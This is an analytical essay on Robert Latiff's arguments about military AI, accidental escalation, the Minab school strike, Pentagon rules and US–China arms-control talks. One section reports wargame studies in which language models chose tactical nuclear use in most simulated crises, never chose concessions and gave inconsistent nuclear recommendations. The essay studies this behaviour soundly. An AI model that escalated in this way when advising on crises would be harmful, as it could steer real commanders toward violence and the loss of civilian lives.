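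Sagan used declassified documents to show how accidents during Cold War crises could have led to nuclear escalation. The near misses included the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise. Latiff agreed that this work was very relevant and said he had not known of it when he wrote his book. But he summarised its lesson as the danger of more weapons in more hands. Sagan's account of how organisations fail supports Latiff's argument better than that lesson does, because it explains how a competent military that wants peace could still start a war by accident.

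None of Sagan's near misses became a nuclear war, however, and the *Vincennes* disaster did not lead to a wider US–Iran war. Reichberg (2024), in *Risks of Weaponry Integrated with Artificial Intelligence*, draws on an argument by Nathan Leys that may help explain such restraint. Leys suggests that autonomous weapons could make it easier to step back from a crisis, because a government can blame a malfunction and its rival can accept the excuse without losing face. A destroyed drone also leaves no grieving family to demand revenge. Reichberg doesn't treat this as proof and notes that Leys also considers the opposite case. The excuse fails if the rival doesn't believe it or has to act before hearing it.

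### Which kinds of AI are dangerous

Reichberg, of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, objects that the book treats all AI as one thing, and gives the example of Aegis, a combat system that helps warships defend themselves against missiles. Aegis works mainly from knowledge that experts have written into it, an early form of AI that engineers understand well. The US military has tested it for years and refined its crews' training, and Reichberg judges that its benefits outweigh its known risks. He thinks most of Latiff's reservations apply only to newer systems based on deep learning, which find patterns in data and often cannot show how they reached a result.

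Latiff accepted the point in his reply. He distinguished expert systems, which are built on orderly data and professional knowledge, from systems such as large language models, which learn from vast amounts of whatever data exist. Those data may be biased or sparse. He also wrote that AI is less prone to deception and invented answers in predictable fields such as logistics, where the data are easy to understand.

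This makes Latiff's claim narrower and more credible, but crews would still have too little time to judge a warning. The *Vincennes* was an Aegis ship, and its crew still misjudged what they were seeing. Better software can reduce false warnings, but a crew with ten minutes will struggle to recognise the ones that remain. Reichberg largely agrees, writing that reliance on machine-generated information under severe time pressure can lead to disaster even when a human gives the final order.

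Other writers on military command share this worry. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, argues that commanders may rely on a recommendation rather than wait for a detailed analysis, and that leaders in a nuclear crisis may feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand the situation. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, warn that excessive use of AI in decisions could cause unintended clashes and leave less room for diplomacy. They also describe a benefit, software that pauses an attack when it detects signs of civilians. They report that researchers at China's Xi'an Technological University used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations. Both works describe plausible ways AI could lead to escalation but do not measure how often it does.

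### Language models in simulated crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the player whose action had changed knew it was unintended.

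At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice after it had chosen extreme nuclear steps short of all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

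That last result seems to support Latiff's fear of haste, but Payne's deadline was the game's final turn and did not give the models less time to think. The result shows what a player does when it expects to lose by a fixed date, which is a different pressure from a missile warning. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from the scenarios'. Finally, the rules rewarded escalation, since the side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game.

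Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found far less nuclear use in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

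The two results are closer than they look, because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If a player chose nuclear use 1.9 per cent of the time, the highest rate in the benchmark, and each choice were independent, about 45 per cent of games would include it. Payne's scoring and the way each side reacts to the other probably explain part of the remaining gap.

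How much the answers vary may matter more to a commander than the average answer. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An officer could repeat a question in seconds but might get two conflicting recommendations and have no time to decide between them. The test used multiple-choice questions in English, without options such as asking for more information or consulting an ally, and had no human answers for comparison.

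An older experiment did compare models with people in a setting close to the naval example. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues put 214 national security experts into 48 teams and gave them a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait. An American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia boats, and a new AI weapon then misfired and killed some of the militia. The researchers gave the same crisis to three OpenAI models, all now outdated. The models and the experts chose about half of the 21 possible actions at similar rates. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to use the AI weapon for automated targeting, but all three models also favored holding fire unless fired upon more strongly than the experts did.

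The researchers told some of the human teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and they also varied how well trained its crew was. Neither change detectably affected what the experts recommended. The sample may have been too small to reveal an effect, but the result fits Latiff's complaint that people who use new weapons pay too little attention to their flaws. None of these experiments tested a human commander working with an AI adviser under a ten-minute limit, which would test his argument more directly.

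### The Iran war and the school at Minab

The most important evidence from a real war comes from Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. O'Connor reports that the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command and intelligence software, helped the two countries strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total reached 13,000 within a month. On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children.

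The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, and press accounts stress different causes. In March The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that American officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once been part of the Iranian base next door. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but investigators found that colleagues missed the note and that the military's systems did not share information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings in the targeting software to recheck old intelligence.

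The role of AI is less clear. *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (International Business Times UK, 2026) summarises an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly blamed reliance on Palantir's system, old intelligence, and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. But the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

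These accounts are compatible, since old data could have caused the same mistake in a war without AI, but a force that strikes 1,000 targets in a day has little time to catch it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that unchallenged false assumptions often cause civilian deaths and that AI can speed up this type of error. If officials did ignore warnings to save time, that supports Latiff's view that haste weakens human checks. But the missed note complicates his picture of the overconnected military, because a better link between systems might have saved the school.

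The Minab strike is weak evidence about accidental escalation because leaders had already chosen to go to war, and nothing in these accounts shows that the strike widened the conflict. The closest precedent involving China is the American bombing of its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three Chinese citizens during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. The United States blamed outdated maps and China rejected that explanation, but the two countries did not fight. However, China was not a party to that war, and its leaders had days to decide how to respond.

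## The talks, rules and limits Latiff proposes

Latiff's proposals range from international talks to the wording of defence contracts. In his 2024 essay, he writes that leaders could solve the problem of arms control if they had the political will, but that better public education or universal military service would probably take generations.

### Talks abroad, debate at home

In the essay, Latiff writes that Americans should "initiate and engage honestly and earnestly in arms control-type discussions" about military uses of new technologies such as AI. He doesn't name the other parties or say what the talks should limit. The phrase could cover a treaty, a shared code of conduct or a hotline.

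*Future Peace* goes a little further in a chapter called "Avoiding War". Reichberg reports that Latiff wants talks to concentrate on safety, especially that of cyber and autonomous weapons. Latiff also wants governments to update the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional ones. Reichberg thinks safety is a promising subject because every country wants to protect its own people from accidents and avoid starting a war by mistake. He would also include decision-support systems in the talks. United Nations discussions in Geneva had concentrated on autonomous weapons and had largely broken down by the time Reichberg wrote. Including decision-support systems fits Latiff's argument, since a human gives the final order in many of the accidents Latiff fears.

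Latiff also asks scientists to restrain themselves, as they have done before, until they have worked out how to use a technology safely. He gives no example, but biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and agreed on safety rules the next year at a conference in Asilomar, California. That precedent may not apply well to military AI, because the biologists were a fairly small community and worked mostly in the open, while much military AI work takes place inside companies, under contract and partly in secret.

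Secrecy also hinders the "broad and very public debate" that Latiff wants. In his 2018 policy brief, he proposes making agencies justify keeping information classified, and giving the government's declassification board aggressive goals and enough staff to meet them. In *Future Peace*, according to the University of Notre Dame, he asks citizens to demand answers from Congress and wants more people with military experience to teach future leaders.

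### Caution without a ban

Latiff opposes a ban on AI in weapons, partly because such weapons could give the leading forces an advantage. He doesn't think anyone can say in general whether the risks of military AI outweigh its benefits, because the answer depends on the application. Reichberg similarly calls campaigns to ban lethal autonomous weapons "increasingly quixotic", though he hopes states might agree to keep computers from making command decisions about nuclear weapons.

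Latiff's 2018 statement that slowing innovation would be "ridiculous" is harder to reconcile with his 2024 essay, in which he writes that the rush to adopt AI calls for "even greater caution". The earlier remark was about development, while much of the later concern is about putting untested systems into service, so a government could in principle invent quickly and deploy slowly. But scientists who pause their work until it is safe are deliberately slowing development, so this distinction doesn't fully reconcile the two statements. Latiff says his critics changed his mind on some points, but he doesn't say whether this was one of them, and he doesn't withdraw the earlier remark.

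### Principles and contracts

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012 and has published principles for responsible AI. Latiff's most specific complaint is that, by early 2024, it had issued no regulations or contract language for its suppliers to follow. Contractors do most of its research, and Latiff writes that "if it is not in the contract, words are meaningless". He wants strict requirements for research, development, testing and deployment. He praises European rules as specific and enforceable, but the European Union's AI Act, then close to adoption, exempts systems used only for military purposes.

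The Pentagon did have some binding internal rules. The January 2023 version of its *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Reichberg calls the review process stringent and suggests that Latiff gives the Pentagon too little credit. Breaking Defense, however, reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term". The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it seems to leave out software that only recommends targets, which is one of Latiff's main concerns.

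Since then the Trump administration has put AI terms into contracts, though not the kind Latiff wanted. In January the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, issued a strategy memo titled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Defense One (2026) reports that the memo gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services. Under that language, uses of AI need only meet the legal standard that applies to military force in general.

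Early in 2026 the department also fell out with the AI company Anthropic over contract terms. In late March a federal court found the department's threats and punitive measures unlawful and issued a preliminary injunction against them, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. Both sides evidently thought the terms were worth fighting over, which supports Latiff's view that contracts matter more than published principles.

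On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*. The order aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. A week later Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how he would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued a new text.

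A draft defence bill in Congress comes closer to Latiff's proposal. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved the bill in June, and that it would write the requirement for human judgment into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the bill would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress. Because the bill covers the planning of attacks, it would apply to some of the software that the directive leaves out. But it doesn't define human judgment, and in June it had not yet reached the Senate floor.

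Meanwhile, the department is organising itself to use more autonomous weapons. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Under a memo of 30 November, the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo. As of late 2026, the Pentagon still has rules on human judgment and testing, but its leaders are pressing for speed.

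### Testing throughout a weapon's life

Latiff "wholeheartedly" supports Lucas's call for intense testing, though the two disagree about whether technology causes wars. Lucas wants a regime of test and evaluation, verification and validation that covers an AI weapon for as long as it is in use. A single test before delivery isn't enough, because a software update or an unfamiliar battlefield can change how a system behaves. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need under realistic conditions. Lucas also wants the regime to establish who is responsible for finding and fixing faults.

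Reichberg cites a suggestion by Mitt Regan and Jovana Davidovic that governments publish their safety criteria to reassure rivals that they could test just as carefully without falling behind. This wouldn't require a treaty, but publishing criteria doesn't prove that a government follows them.

The head of a Norwegian defence company told Reichberg that careful testing of advanced military systems can take more than eight years, while the Pentagon has given itself ten months from the November memo to get its new command running. Even careful testing would miss some dangers, because an accident between two automated forces may depend on how their software interacts, and neither side can test its systems against a rival's secret code. Crews therefore need training in when to distrust a machine. According to Reichberg, *Future Peace* recommends serious investment in training as well as thorough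 testing of software.

### What if rivals do not follow?

Bratton accepts that the United States could improve its civics teaching, its dealings with the arms industry and its choice of military AI. But he asks what such reforms would mean "if other powers do not do the same". China and Russia are building similar weapons, and the United States does not decide alone whether a war happens.

Latiff said it would be unrealistic to expect his measures alone to make the world peaceful. He argued that the United States will remain a key power for a long time and often gives other countries "leadership and a way forward", though they frequently copy its aggressiveness and arms spending.

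This reply doesn't fully answer Bratton. A country has much less reason to copy a rival's decision to do without a weapon than to copy the weapon itself. The history of biological weapons shows both the influence and the limits of American leadership. President Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for Moscow, and governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention three years later. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, cite the convention as an example of how countries can establish a norm against a dangerous technology. But the Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

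Bratton's objection is also weaker against some proposals than others. Better testing, training and contracts would protect American troops from their own faulty weapons even if China did nothing. A pause in research could leave the United States behind if China carried on. Talks need China's participation but demand little of the United States. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials say such talks also give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

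### Counting missiles and checking software

Arms control worked best for the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, when each could count the other's weapons. A long-range missile is large, takes a long time to build and needs a silo, a submarine or a heavy vehicle to launch it. Satellites can photograph many of these launchers. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors could compare what they found at a base with what the host country had declared.

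If the United States and China agreed to ban drones that choose their own targets, inspectors could count the drones but couldn't tell from the outside which ones broke the rule. A software update could let a drone that had needed an operator's approval attack without it, and copying that update to a thousand others would leave nothing for a satellite to photograph. Neither military would willingly show inspectors its code, which might reveal how to defeat the drone, and either could change the code after the inspectors left. The two sides would also have to agree on what they were banning. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap even within American policy.

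Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, apply this reasoning to all advanced AI. The same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. They conclude that verification against a hostile government is almost impossible. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section of the paper that makes these points, and that they edited it.

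They also distrust China's motives. Beijing, they argue, favours AI arms control because it is behind in advanced models and chips and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They also argue that China intends to cheat, while American courts and institutions would make the United States comply. As precedents, they cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of Cold War agreements. They want Washington to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud computing, and to develop AI as fast as possible, rather than negotiate.

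The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that their fear of cheating is reasonable. But their evidence about China comes mainly from trade and technology disputes, not from its record under arms-control agreements. Their proposal to restrict China's access to computing power also weakens their claim that it is not open to inspections or ceilings. They admit that some chips get past current controls, citing three men charged in Singapore with fraud over servers believed to contain restricted Nvidia chips. If better enforcement could track chips well enough for an embargo, it might also help to verify a treaty.

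Their argument is also about limits on AI in general, while Latiff proposes talks about its military uses. Governments don't need to count each other's AI models to agree that only a human may order a nuclear strike. Such a promise is hard to verify, but leaders have their own reason to keep it because they don't want to lose control of their weapons.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

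Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made that promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, China published its first arms control white paper with a chapter on space, cyberspace and AI, according to *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang, 2025). Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, explains that Beijing blames the growing danger on the "unilateralism of specific countries", not on the technologies themselves.

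Latiff wants to update the Outer Space Treaty, and China is also interested in rules for space, but its complaints are largely about American systems. The white paper opposes the use of commercial satellites to intervene in other countries' wars. Jiang worries that the United States could arm Starlink satellites as part of Golden Dome. He writes that Starlink plans to launch 40,000 satellites, while China has fewer than 1,000 in orbit. Negotiations over a new space treaty could therefore begin with an argument about which side has to give up more.

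Jiang's proposals are more detailed than Latiff's. He proposes that both countries promise not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear command systems. He also proposes that they keep unmanned vehicles carrying nuclear weapons out of the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, as a first step toward a worldwide ban. He admits his measures fall far short of credible and verifiable assurances.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier, and inspectors had not visited either side's bases since 2020. The treaty ended just as Washington and Beijing were moving toward looser understandings about AI. There is no sign that Latiff's proposals influenced either development.

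In May 2026 a summit in Beijing produced an agreement to start new talks on AI safety. Kritski and Almeida noted in July that neither government was ready to slow down, because each feared that restraint would help the other. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements don't specify who will staff the channel, which incidents count or what should happen after an alert. Without shared criteria, one government could still mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

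Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

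As Bessent describes it, the understanding is broader than the 2024 promise because it also covers conventional weapons. But it would do little about hasty decisions by humans, such as the crew of the *Vincennes* or the commander in the fictional crisis near Taiwan. The word "major" might also exempt a single autonomous weapon, which could start a larger conflict by firing on the wrong ship.

Less prominent military talks may do more to reduce that danger. Officers from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to the Chinese defence ministry's statement in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Later that month, in Shanghai, the two sides reviewed how well they were following their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according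 to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). These rules cover conduct that each side can observe, so they avoid much of the difficulty of inspecting software.

Robin Geiss, who directs the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, has suggested a more ambitious step, a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds that scientists would define. He proposed it in a lecture in Beijing, reported by Yang in *‘Machine warfare is coming’*, where he called a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now and said he would like the United States and China to take up the moratorium. Scientists would have a role, as they do in Latiff's call for self-restraint, but governments would have to commit themselves too. A moratorium could leave existing weapons in service, so Latiff could support it and still oppose a ban. But it would be a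 deliberate slowdown of the kind he dismissed in 2018.
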